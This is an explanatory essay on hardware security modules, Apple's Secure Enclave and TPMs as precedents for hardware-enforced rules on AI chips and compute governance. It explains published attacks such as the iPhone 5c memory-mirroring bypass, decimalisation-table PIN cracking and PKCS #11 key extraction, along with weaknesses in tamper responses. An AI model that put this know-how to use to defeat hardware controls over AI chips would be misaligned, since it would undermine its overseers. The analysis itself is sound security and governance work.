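# Hardware security modules, secure enclaves and trusted platform modules as precedents for enforcing rules on AI in silicon

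## What does it mean to enforce a rule in hardware?

A rule is enforced in hardware when a physical device restricts how a computer or its data can be used, and the other software on the machine cannot switch that restriction off. Three families of device have long enforced such rules. A hardware security module (HSM) is a separate, physically protected computer that holds cryptographic keys and uses them only through a fixed set of commands. Apple's Secure Enclave is a security coprocessor built into the company's main chips. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standardised chip or firmware component that stores a record of the software a computer started with, signs reports of that record and releases secrets according to it. Researchers and legislators have begun to propose similar devices for the chips that train and run AI models, and the history of these three families is the closest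 available evidence of how such proposals might work in practice.

The case for a separate device starts from the fact that a program guarding a computer runs on the computer it guards. Osborn and Challener, in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, trace the TPM back to the malware of the late 1990s and the difficulty of fighting it with antivirus programs alone, since "software cannot effectively verify itself". An antivirus program has no advantage over malicious code that runs with the same privileges. Moving the safeguard into firmware, the low-level software a device runs to operate itself, does not help much. According to *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report by Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) from the US standards institute NIST, an attacker who has broken a machine's firmware can most likely get round any safeguard written there too. The report cites LoJax, malware discovered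 in 2018, which sat in the firmware and survived a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

### The terms

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* gives the example of SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits, whether the input is a single byte or many gigabytes. Changing one bit of the input produces a radically different output. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* adds that it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. When engineers hash a program before it runs, they call the result a measurement. Comparing it with a later measurement shows whether anyone has altered the program, but not whether the original program was any good.

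An encryption key is a long secret number that makes data unreadable to anyone without it. Some methods use the same key to lock and unlock data. Others use a pair of keys, a public key that the owner hands out and a private key that the owner keeps. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The signer combines the hash of a document with the private key, and anyone who has the public key can check that the signature fits the document but can't forge one. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. A chip maker can sign a certificate for a key inside each chip it sells, so that anyone who already trusts the maker's public key can tell a genuine chip's signature from an imitation's. This works only if the private key stays inside the chip, because anyone who copies it can impersonate the chip without being detected by the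 signature check.

A device also usually accepts firmware only if its maker has signed it. The component that checks the signature must itself be checked by another, and so on down to the root of trust, which everyone assumes behaves correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. One of the definitions collected in NIST's *roots of trust* calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". On Apple's devices the root is the Boot ROM, unchangeable code that, according to Apple's *Hardware security overview*, is put into the chip during fabrication. Trust then passes up a chain in which each piece of software checks or measures the next before handing over control. Bartock and colleagues note that making the root unchangeable stops an attacker from rewriting it but also stops the maker from repairing it, so it is sensible to keep it as small as possible.

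Two further terms describe attacks on the physical chip rather than the mathematics. A side channel is information that leaks through a physical effect of a computation, such as how long it takes or how much power it draws. An observer with enough readings may be able to work out the key. Fault injection means disturbing the chip so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a check. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that electronics work only within a certain range of voltage and clock frequency, and that security controls may fail outside that range. Apple therefore includes monitoring circuits that tolerate a wider range than the rest of the Secure Enclave. If they detect a voltage or frequency outside the permitted range, they stop the Secure Enclave's clocks until the next reset.

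### The three parts of a hardware rule

A simple example is a rule that a phone stops accepting passcodes after ten wrong guesses. Apple makes each guess take about 80 milliseconds, according to its guide *Passcodes and passwords*. Without this limit, a machine guessing at that pace could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in a little over 13 minutes and all six-digit codes in about 22 hours. The limit allows it to try only one in a thousand of the four-digit codes.

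If the operating system keeps the count of passcode attempts and stores it in ordinary memory, the rule binds only people who control neither the operating system nor the memory. The iPhone 5c, which had no Secure Enclave, could be attacked through either one. After the FBI recovered one from a terrorist suspect in December 2015, it tried and failed to persuade Apple to build a version of iOS that allowed unlimited attempts, as *iPhone 5c NAND mirroring attack* recounts. Apple could have removed the limit because it writes the operating system. Later in 2016, Sergei Skorobogatov, a researcher at Cambridge, got around the limit through the memory instead. With physical access to the phone and some inexpensive tools, he could reset the count by working with copies of the memory chip. The University of Cambridge's *Security Analysis of Apple iPhone 5c* puts the time to find a four-digit code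 at less than a day. The phone lacked rollback protection, a mechanism that stops a device from returning to an older stored value.

Apple's later design moves the count out of reach. In devices first released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip keeps it and accepts guesses only from the Secure Enclave with which Apple paired it. The chip adds one to the count before it examines a guess. If the guess is right, it releases a value that the phone needs to decrypt the owner's data; once the count passes the permitted maximum, it erases that value. (What the owner sees after the tenth failure on an iPhone depends on a setting. With Erase Data on, the phone removes all its contents, and otherwise it locks and must connect to a Mac or PC.)

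This arrangement has three parts, and any rule in hardware needs all of them.

The first is something that other people need and only the device can supply. Here it is a secret, made up of the value in the storage chip and a key unique to each phone, which the Secure Enclave's own software can use but not read. Without such a secret, a thief could copy the encrypted data to a faster computer and guess the passcode there, with no limit on attempts. A physical path can serve the same purpose. Apple places an encryption engine between a phone's flash storage and its main memory, so that files have to pass through it. If the data can travel by another route, or if a second copy of the secret exists, the rule can be bypassed.

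The next part is the logic that decides when to grant use of the secret or the path. In the passcode case, this logic is tiny. It compares two values, adds one, and compares again. Small logic is easier to get right, and the Apple overview describes the company's security hardware as deliberately confined to "limited and discretely defined functions".

The third part is a boundary around the other two. Apple's storage chip has tamper detection, its own unchangeable code and an encrypted link to the Secure Enclave. A boundary can be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, or tamper-responsive, so that the device detects interference and acts at once, for example by deliberately erasing its keys (zeroisation). GCSB's *Hardware Security Modules* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, describes one such boundary, a conductive mesh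 inside hard resin with circuitry that monitors the mesh for changes in its electrical properties. According to the same chapter, though, a good tamper response leaves the module unusable.

Apple also enforces the ten-guess rule outside the phone, in its data centres, where clusters of HSMs guard backup copies of customers' passwords. After the tenth failed attempt, the cluster destroys the record. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the company has also destroyed the access cards that would have let an administrator change the firmware. Nobody can make an exception for a customer either, so an owner who forgets the code and fails ten times loses the backup.

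### Three families of device

An HSM protects keys for the institution that owns them and does not release them, even to the staff who run the device. An application sends in data and receives the encrypted or signed result, while the key stays inside. The GCSB chapter lists cash machines, electronic funds transfer and point-of-sale networks as the traditional uses, and also includes protecting the keys that certificate authorities use to sign certificates.

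The Secure Enclave withholds keys from the phone's operating system, limits passcode guesses, and checks whether a face or fingerprint matches the enrolled one. It protects the phone's owner against anyone else holding the phone, whether a thief or a police officer. Engineers also use "enclave" to mean a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a general-purpose processor isolated from the machine's operating system. TEEs are a different technology, important mainly in servers, where their use is called confidential computing.

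A TPM prevents less than an HSM or a secure enclave does. It will not sign a false report of the measurements it holds, and it can keep a secret locked unless those measurements match a chosen state, which is known as sealing. But the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard, explained in a 2008 summary that a TPM "cannot control the software that is running on a PC" and that other applications decide what to do with the information it stores. A TPM typically serves an employer or an online service that wants to know a machine's state before trusting it. Bartock and colleagues class the TPM as a special type of HSM. That is fair for key storage, but the two do such different jobs that separate names are clearer.

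### Preventing, recording and proving

A device can prevent an act, record it, or prove to someone else what happened. Discussions of AI chips often blur these functions, but the TPM's limited role shows the difference between them.

Apple's secure boot prevents an operating system from loading unless it carries Apple's signature. Measured boot, which relies on a TPM, only records what the machine runs. Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) describes how the machine takes a hash of each component before running it and stores the results in the TPM. A computer with a doctored boot loader still starts, but the TPM holds evidence that anyone can check afterwards.

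A remote party can't rely much on evidence stored on the machine itself, because the software that reads it out might misreport it. In the course slides *TPM 101*, Ariel Segall calls an unsigned reading only a "report from software about software". The remedy is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it has loaded. The TPM signs its measurements together with a number the requester has just generated, so that nobody can pass off an old report as current.

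Prevention works without anyone checking, but proof depends on someone who requests the report, knows what a good one looks like and has the power to act on a bad one. A company can refuse a suspect laptop access to its network, but if nobody requests the report, the laptop keeps working as before. Sealing lies between the two because the chip itself immediately withholds a secret if the machine's recorded state doesn't match the expected one, though it blocks access only to that secret.

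The best-known current proposal for AI chips is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require a way of proving where advanced processors are, in order to catch smuggling to China. It would not disable a chip found in the wrong country, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review. The proof need not come from the chip, since site inspections or sworn declarations would also satisfy the text. One of the bill's sponsors, Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for next year that would go much further, to prevention, by requiring each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. In early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip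 sales*, but it was not yet law. Nvidia has meanwhile said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### Three kinds of limit on AI

Location is only one of the things a government or company might want to limit. The possible limits fall into three kinds. Limits on computation restrict how much arithmetic a developer may perform, where, and on which chips. Limits on identity restrict which software and which model may run. Limits on behaviour restrict what the model outputs or does, regardless of who runs it or how few chips they use.

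Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, offer examples of all three. Their proposal puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof casing together with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that sits between the chip and the outside world and checks its work against agreed rules. That is the physical path again, with logic and a boundary. They separate verification, in which the user of a chip makes a checkable claim to somebody else, from rules that the device enforces itself, and their examples fill a grid. (A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model.)

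| Limit on | Recording | Proving | Preventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | A running count of the operations behind each intermediate result | A signed claim that training took fewer than a stated number of operations | A block on any step that would carry a training run past a threshold |
| Identity | A log of every device that received the weights | A signed claim that the weights went only to a named set of devices | Encryption that only approved devices can undo |
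| Behaviour | Scores from automated tests at intervals during training | A signed test result for a particular model, with model and test both kept secret | A halt to training if the score passes a capability threshold |

These are sketches, and Petrie and colleagues say they are not confident that all of them would be practicable or even desirable. The bottom row is also weak because each entry in it concerns a test score, which is a proxy for what the model will do in use. They rule out an automatic check on some matters, writing that "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip". They also suggest approving a model for use only with particular safeguards in place. The chip would then enforce a limit on identity by checking which software runs, in the hope that this software produces the required behaviour.

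*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms for AI chips into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that most of the highly feasible ones either monitor or work through administrative channels such as regulatory reporting. The paper counts three others among the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty: on-chip metering of computation, proof of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches. All three are still at the research stage.

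To enforce the ten-guess rule, the chip only had to make a comparison and keep a count. Only some of the entries in the grid look like tasks of that sort, and it is not yet clear which of the grid's tasks an HSM, a Secure Enclave or a TPM has ever carried out.

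## How does a hardware security module keep a key from its own operators?

Hardware security modules are the oldest of the three families. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) traces them to the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed box for managing bank customers' PINs. Banks had realised that commercial operating systems were unlikely to protect PINs well enough, particularly from bank staff. An administrator with full control of a computer can read its memory, so the banks moved the keys to a separate computer that the administrator could use but not look inside.

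Staff still have to install, back up, repair and dispose of this second computer, and each job gives them a chance to take the key. A module therefore needs rules for the people who handle it as well as a secure enclosure. The key at the top of the internet's naming system is a good example of both, because its operators publish their rules and let outsiders watch.

### From generation to destruction

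The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures that let a computer check that an answer is genuine. The signatures form a chain that ends in a single key pair, the root key signing key, or root key. Anyone who copied its private half could sign false records that computers checking DNSSEC would accept. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a function called IANA. The root key signs the working keys, which a US company, Verisign, holds and uses to sign the root's everyday records.

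IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) covers the root key's whole life, starting with a planned ceremony at which an HSM generates the key pair. Generating the pair inside the module matters because erasing the private key achieves nothing if somebody already has a copy. In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) describe how IBM's 4758 module does this for the key pair that proves its identity. The module generates the pair from an internal source of random numbers and exports only the public key, for which the factory then signs a certificate.

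A module usually stores its keys in two layers. It keeps a master key in a small memory that it can erase quickly, and it encrypts every other key under that one. The encrypted keys can sit in ordinary storage because they are useless without the master key. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that a module under attack can't count on having enough power to erase flash memory, which keeps its contents without electricity, but it can immediately wipe the small battery-backed memory that holds the master key.

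Once the key is in service, people can access it only through the module's commands, and different commands require different credentials. For the modules that hold the newest root key, ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) lists four types of credential: one to operate the key, one to administer the module, one to read its logs and one to transfer encrypted copies to a backup module. Making a backup takes both the operating and transfer credentials. Many organisations would assign these roles to different people, but ICANN planned to give each of its outside representatives a credential of each type, so its protection comes from the number of people who must take part rather than from dividing the roles among them.

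Backups are necessary because a key that exists in only one machine is lost if that machine fails. IANA makes two encrypted copies for each of its facilities, on smartcards or backup modules, and seals them in signed, tamper-evident bags. The key can't enter service until all the copies have arrived. If a courier loses track of one, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it.

When a new root key replaces an old one, the old key stays in reserve for 30 days and then expires. Staff must destroy it at the next ceremony at each site and may not keep an archive copy. One key, which IANA began preparing in April 2023, will be destroyed without ever having signed anything in production. That month, IANA learned that the maker of its modules was ending production and offered no successor. The modules could not transfer a private key to another manufacturer's device, so the rule that kept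 the key from its operators also tied them to one supplier, and they had to generate a new key on new hardware. According to ICANN, the replacement first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, and the switch to it was set for 11 October 2026 to give computers across the internet time to add it as a trusted key.

### Splitting a secret among seven people

The master key needs a backup too, and whoever held that backup could decrypt all the other keys. According to Anderson's chapter, banks early on built the master key from two or three components and kept them in different safes under different departments. If the components are random numbers that add up to the key, one alone reveals nothing about it, but the key can't be rebuilt if any department loses its component.

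A threshold scheme removes this weakness. It gives a share to each of *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild the secret, while *k* − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that *k* points determine a curve whose equation has *k* coefficients. For example, two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

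Suppose the secret is 13 and any three of seven holders should be able to recover it. The scheme combines the secret with two random numbers, say 10 and 2, in the formula *f*(*x*) = 13 + 10*x* + 2*x*². All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. (A real system would use a much larger prime.) Holder number *x* receives the value *f*(*x*).

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
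|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 8 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

The secret is *f*(0), which nobody receives. Together, holders 1, 2 and 3 can calculate it as 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3), or 24 − 21 + 10 = 13. Holders 2, 4 and 6 can apply the same multipliers to their own shares to get 21 − 0 + 9 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. Other groups of three need different multipliers but always get 13.

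If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they can work out that the secret is 24 − 21 + *f*(3), or 3 plus a number they don't have. That number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different secret. All 17 secrets remain equally likely, so the two holders have learned nothing about the real one.

The choice of *k* sets how many people it takes to abuse the secret and how many it takes to block its use. With seven holders, raising *k* from three to five raises the number of conspirators needed from three to five, but lowers the number of absentees who can block use from five to three. IANA's policy requires three of seven crypto officers to act together to activate a module for ordinary signing, and five of seven recovery share holders to rebuild the master key from its shares. The higher threshold makes sense for recovery, which should be rare. The recovery holders keep their shares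 themselves and prove once a year that they still have them, whereas the officers' credentials stay inside the secure facility.

Requiring several shares does not protect a key if the holders hand them over. Anderson found that bank managers often gave both components to the visiting engineer to avoid typing them in themselves. In one case, a dishonest engineer had the custodians enter the components through a laptop that recorded every keystroke. Anderson also found a cash machine's master keys on paper in a branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could look them up.

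### The root key ceremony

The root key ceremony makes this kind of carelessness difficult. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, it usually takes place four times a year, and the root key is used each time to sign the working keys for a three-month period. The two facilities, one on each coast of the United States, have seven crypto officers each. All 14 officers and the seven recovery share holders come from organisations unconnected with ICANN, Verisign or the ICANN affiliate that operates the key.

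A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a file of the public keys that need signatures, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, the officers collect their smartcards from deposit boxes inside a safe. Each box opens only with two keys, the officer's own and a guard key that belongs to the staff member running the ceremony. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), that staff member may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal witness. One of the outside representatives writes in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the job is partly to hold a key and partly to watch, checking seals, serial numbers and the condition of the tamper-evident bags.

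Three officers' cards then go into the module one at a time, and a quorum of officers must stay in the room while the module is active. All the cards have the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the PIN adds almost nothing to security. Security depends on the cards, the locked boxes and the people watching.

Those people also enforce a rule that the hardware does not. The policy allows the root key to sign only the root's set of keys, apart from self-signatures that prove possession, but a general-purpose module will sign any data an authorised user sends it. If three officers activated the module and nobody checked the file, it would produce a valid signature on the wrong keys without the private key ever leaving the module. Preventing theft of the key therefore does not prevent its misuse through commands the module is supposed to accept.

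The ceremony also limits how long a mistake can last. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days in the future. The root therefore depends on people meeting regularly, which the COVID-19 pandemic put in doubt. In April 2020 IANA revised its policy to cover signing further ahead in an emergency. The extra signatures stay in secure storage until they come within the normal time limit, so Verisign does not hold a large stock of them.

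### The box

All of these rules would be useless if a thief could open the module and read its memory. Anderson explains that early modules ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and destroyed the keys. The most dangerous attacker was the maintenance engineer, who could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Later designs sealed in everything sensitive and left the batteries outside, and Anderson notes that the sealed part of the 4758 therefore contained nothing to service.

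The 4758 is the best-documented example of such a design. It went on sale in August 1997 as a card that plugged into an ordinary PC and contained its own small computer. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that it earned the world's first certificate at the highest level of the US government's standard for such devices.

Smith and Weingart describe how the engineers wrapped its electronics in flexible sheets containing a grid of fine conductors, like a gift-wrapped parcel. A thin, flat cable leaves through the folds, because an ordinary connector would have needed a hole in the sheets. The engineers then embedded the parcel in a hard potting material. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the material around them, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly cut through the potting without disturbing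 them. A monitoring circuit checks the several layers of grid for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, including accidental contact between layers.

When the circuit detects a change, it connects the power line of the key memory to ground and isolates the memory's other connections, so that no current can reach the memory and preserve the data. It does this without the main processor, because if erasure depended on software, an attacker who crashed or slowed the processor would have time to read the keys. The monitoring circuit runs on the same battery that preserves the keys, so it works even when the card has no external power.

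An attacker might try to prevent the erasure instead of avoiding the grid. Memory chips can retain their contents without power if they are cold enough or exposed to strong radiation, so the 4758 also has temperature and radiation sensors.

| Condition | Danger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature too low | Memory keeps its contents after losing power | Erase the keys |
| Strong ionising radiation | Memory keeps its contents; circuits may malfunction | Erase the keys |
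| Temperature too high | The processor makes errors | Stop the processor; erase the keys above the storage limit |
| Supply voltage too low | The processor makes errors | Stop the processor until the voltage recovers |
| Supply voltage too high | The processor makes errors | Erase the keys |
| Irregular clock signal | The processor makes errors | Use internally generated clocks |

A memory cell that holds the same value for years can develop a lasting tendency to return to it. Anderson reports that in one module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits came back when the power returned, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4758's software counters this by periodically changing every stored 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0.

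The module must also protect its keys from the programs running inside it, since customers could write their own. Dyer and colleagues describe a second, much smaller processor that controls a set of one-way locks. As the module starts up, each stage of software closes another lock before handing control to the next, and only a complete reset opens them again. By the time a customer's application runs, it cannot read the start-up code's secrets or change that code. The owner can therefore reload the module with good software even if an application is thoroughly compromised.

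Anderson and his students spent much of the period from 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758. They found flaws in the commands of the banking software that most customers ran on it, but never found a way through its hardware. This is strong evidence that the hardware resists tampering, because the team was skilled, had several years and could study an unusually open design. It is not proof, and Smith and Weingart themselves wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists. The sealed package also trapped heat, which limited how fast the components could run, and an AI chip produces far more heat than a 1990s processor.

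### False alarms

A module that erases itself protects a key's secrecy but makes the key less available. It can't wait for confirmation of an attack, because by then the attacker might have the key. Smith and Weingart acknowledge that cold storage or a clumsy battery change would wipe a 4758 that nobody had attacked. Anderson points out that aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases its keys when frozen can't travel reliably through normal distribution channels. He and his colleagues bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

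It is difficult for the manufacturer to safely revive a module that was erased without having been attacked, because the module has no secret left with which to prove that it is genuine. A well-funded attacker could open a module, alter it, reassemble it well enough to pass inspection, and then send it in for revival. IBM's engineers designed a revival procedure that would have wiped any remaining secrets and marked the module's new certificate with a warning, but the support team decided not to offer it.

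Owners therefore treat the module as disposable and the key as something to restore from a backup. IANA keeps duplicate equipment and encrypted copies of the key at both of its facilities, so if one module fails, replacing it takes money and some work, but the key is not lost. Part of the security problem then moves to the backups, which must also be guarded, and to the recovery procedure, which requires its own quorum because it is another way to get at the key.

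When ICANN replaced the DNS root's modules, it gave up some of the tamper response. The old modules met the highest level of the US standard and kept monitoring for tampering when the power was off. The new ones meet the level below. ICANN wanted a module that could keep its key through long periods in a safe without external power, and it warned that dependence on long-life batteries can be a single point of failure. It also argued that it would respond the same way to intruders reaching the modules, whichever type it owned. This is a reasonable choice for a device that stays in a guarded safe and is taken out in front of witnesses. It would be harder to justify for a device held by the person it is supposed to restrain, because nobody else would notice the intrusion.

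### What a certificate shows

The US standard in question is FIPS 140, and the current version is FIPS 140-3. Laboratories licensed by the government test each module and NIST issues the certificate. There are four levels. (The technical requirements are in an international standard that readers have to buy, so ICANN relied partly on an earlier public draft for its comparison of Levels 3 and 4.)

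| Level | Physical protection | Operator's proof of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; the module may consist only of software | None required |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings | A role, such as administrator |
| 3 | Hard casing or coating; erasure when someone opens a cover or door; protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, or tests showing safe behaviour | Individual identity |
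| 4 | Tamper detection and erasure around the whole module; built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against fault injection | Individual identity, proved in more than one way |

Anderson describes a "huge gap" between Levels 3 and 4 in the older versions of the standard, and says experts can often attack Level 3 devices easily. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels, and the government adopted the lowest three and the highest. Many of the better commercial products were built to fall between Levels 3 and 4. When IANA chose its original modules, it found only one viable product line with Level 4 certification overall. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* notes that the modules that protect certificate authorities' keys are commonly certified at Level 3.

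A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. The laboratory rates a module separately in areas such as physical security, authentication and self-tests, and the overall level is the lowest of these ratings. A module with Level 4 physical security may therefore be Level 3 overall. NIST's *Certificate #4955*, for example, covers firmware at Level 2 and expires in January 2030. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* explains that the certified module may be only one card inside the product on sale.

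A *FIPS 140-2 Consolidated Validation Certificate* allows a product to claim compliance only while it uses the exact version that the laboratory tested. Repairing a security flaw changes the version, so for a time customers may have to choose between the certified software and the safer software. The same document states that nobody has tested the product's reliability. Most importantly, a certificate can show that the module requires three cards, but not that three independent people hold them, because it does not assess the module's owner.

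A certificate can also lapse without any change to the device. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day FIPS 140-2 modules could count as active for new systems, after which their certificates move to a historical list. Modules with historical certificates keep running, as Allison points out in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, and existing systems may continue to use them, but federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. IANA had already allowed for this in its policy, which accepts an older Level 4 module whether its certificate is "current or historical".

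## Why can a module that never leaks its key still be misused?

Anderson's team never got through the casing of the IBM 4758, but two researchers from the same Cambridge laboratory used one to work out bank customers' PINs by sending it only commands its designers meant it to accept. The key used to derive the PINs never left the module.

An HSM is good at preventing anyone from copying a key, but it can limit the key to the work its owner wants only as far as somebody can write those wishes down as conditions on commands. It can check that a caller has logged in, that this caller may use this command, and that the key is marked for this type of work, but it can't check what the caller wants the result for. A request to sign a certificate for google.com looks the same whether it comes from an employee or from an intruder with the employee's access. A chip meant to limit what an AI model says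 or does would face the same difficulty.

Keeping the key inside the module still limits misuse. A thief with a copy of the key can use it anywhere and indefinitely, while an intruder who can only send commands to the module has to stop when the owner cuts the connection. But the intruder keeps everything the module has already produced for them, including signatures that other computers will go on accepting.

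### Safe commands in unsafe combinations

A module's set of commands is called its application programming interface, or API. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) described a family of attacks in which every command is valid and only the sequence is unexpected. In a bank, the attacker would typically be a programmer with ordinary access to the computer connected to the module.

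Banks widely adopted the Visa Security Module in the 1980s to protect PINs on cash machine networks. Each new cash machine received its key in components, carried by different people. The module's command for combining components accepted some inputs that produced a predictable key. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key under a cash machine's key, so that the machine could check PINs when the network was down. Each command had a legitimate purpose and disclosed nothing by itself. But a programmer could use the first to create a predictable key, use the second to encrypt the PIN key under it, and then decrypt the result to get the key from which the bank calculated its customers' PINs.

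Whether a command is safe therefore depends on all the others. The 4758's standard banking software had about 150 commands, partly because it had to stay compatible with older modules. Reviewing 150 commands one at a time would take 150 checks, but reviewing every pair would take 11,175, and reviewing every group of three would take more than half a million.

The same software also weakened the rule that several people must cooperate to load a key. It had one permission for the person who entered the first component and another for everyone else. If a bank split a key among five people, the first person and any one of the other four could load a key of their own choosing, without the remaining three. Each person added to the scheme created another possible pair of conspirators. IBM suggested testing each key on arrival, but Bond and Anderson replied that a dishonest holder could prepare two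 keys, submit the good one for testing and use the other for the attack.

In a later textbook chapter, *API Attacks*, Anderson draws the broader lesson that dividing a task between a trusted component and a less trusted one is very often unsafe.

### From 5,000 guesses to 15

The PIN attack on the 4758 did not require a key. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, studied the command that checks whether a PIN is correct, which returns only yes or no. Trying the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs one by one takes about 5,000 guesses on average, and a thief at a cash machine gets only three. A corrupt programmer could send guesses straight to the module, which could check about 60 a second, but this would find only about 24 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, a risk that banks accepted.

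The weakness was in a conversion table. Many banks calculated a customer's PIN by encrypting the account number with a secret key. The result used 16 different symbols, but a keypad has only ten digits, so a table converted each symbol to a digit. The program calling the module supplied this table with every request, and many modules did not treat it as sensitive. By altering the table, a programmer could test whether the PIN contained a particular digit, instead of whether it was one particular number. About a third of all four-digit numbers contain any given digit, so either answer eliminates at least a third of the possibilities, whereas an ordinary wrong guess eliminates only one of 10,000.

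Bond and Zieliński needed an average of 15 well-chosen guesses to find a PIN, and 24 at worst. This leaves little room for improvement, because a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, and reducing 10,000 to one takes just over 13 halvings. Their method raised the number of PINs found in half an hour from 24 to about 7,000. At a withdrawal limit of £300 a card, that put £2.1 million at risk, although they estimated that one person could collect only £30,000 to £50,000 a day from cash machines.

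They confirmed the attack on a 4758 and, for the Visa module, checked it against the published commands. Auditors would have struggled to notice 15 extra checks among millions. Even an alarm triggered by three failures in a row might not have gone off, since a customer's correct entry would reset the count.

The fix was simple for banks that used the standard table, because the module could reject any other. Banks with their own tables needed a way to authenticate them, which meant expensive changes to old mainframe software. Bond and Zieliński preferred abandoning the tables and storing randomly chosen PINs in an encrypted database, as some banks already did.

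### Keys with conflicting permissions

Banking modules had specialised commands, but much other security hardware follows a general standard, PKCS #11, which lets an application work with devices from different manufacturers. The standard claimed that a key marked "sensitive" could never leave the device in readable form, and that a key marked "unextractable" could not leave even in encrypted form. It also claimed that these protections would hold even if an attacker stole the user's PIN or tampered with the commands.

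Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, showed that a user can extract secret keys from a device that follows the standard. PKCS #11 gives each key a set of permissions, such as permission to encrypt data, decrypt data or encrypt other keys for transport. Applications can set these permissions independently, although some of them conflict. If the same key may both encrypt other keys and decrypt data, a user can export a secret key in encrypted form and then have the device decrypt it as if it were an ordinary message. The device follows its rules at each step. Künnemann (2015) observes that even a faithful implementation of the standard breaks the standard's promise to keep such keys secret.

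Marking a key unextractable blocks this route, but the standard also has commands that make a new key by altering an existing one in a known way. Clulow found that an attacker could use a set of these related keys to recover the original, even if it was marked unextractable. An amateur could carry out the remaining search. Clulow cites earlier work in which a circuit board costing about $1,000 completed a search of that size in 22 hours.

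Seven years later, in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010) tested 17 commercial devices with a program called Tookan. It identified the functions each device supported, built a mathematical model of the device, searched the model for a sequence of commands that exposed a key, and tried that sequence on the real device. They found nine devices vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions.

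A longer list on the website of secgroup, the Venice research group behind the project, covers 18 devices, of which ten were vulnerable. In six of the ten, the first flaw Tookan found was that the device returned a supposedly sensitive key on request, which the standard forbids. Only three were first broken by a combination of permitted commands. All the devices were USB sticks or smartcards, so the failure rate is weak evidence about the expensive modules in banks. A more useful result is that every device able to export sensitive keys in encrypted form was open to some attack, and the others were safe because they lacked that function.

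### DigiNotar

The researchers in these experiments looked for flaws in the commands, but an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, did not need one to misuse its signing keys. DigiNotar signed certificates for websites and Dutch government services. It kept the keys in an HSM connected to its internal network, in a room protected by interlocking doors, a PIN and a hand scanner.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the breach, which the security company Fox-IT investigated. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that contained the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder took control of all eight servers that managed certificates. The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not determine the total, because the logs were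 on those servers and the intruder had deleted records.

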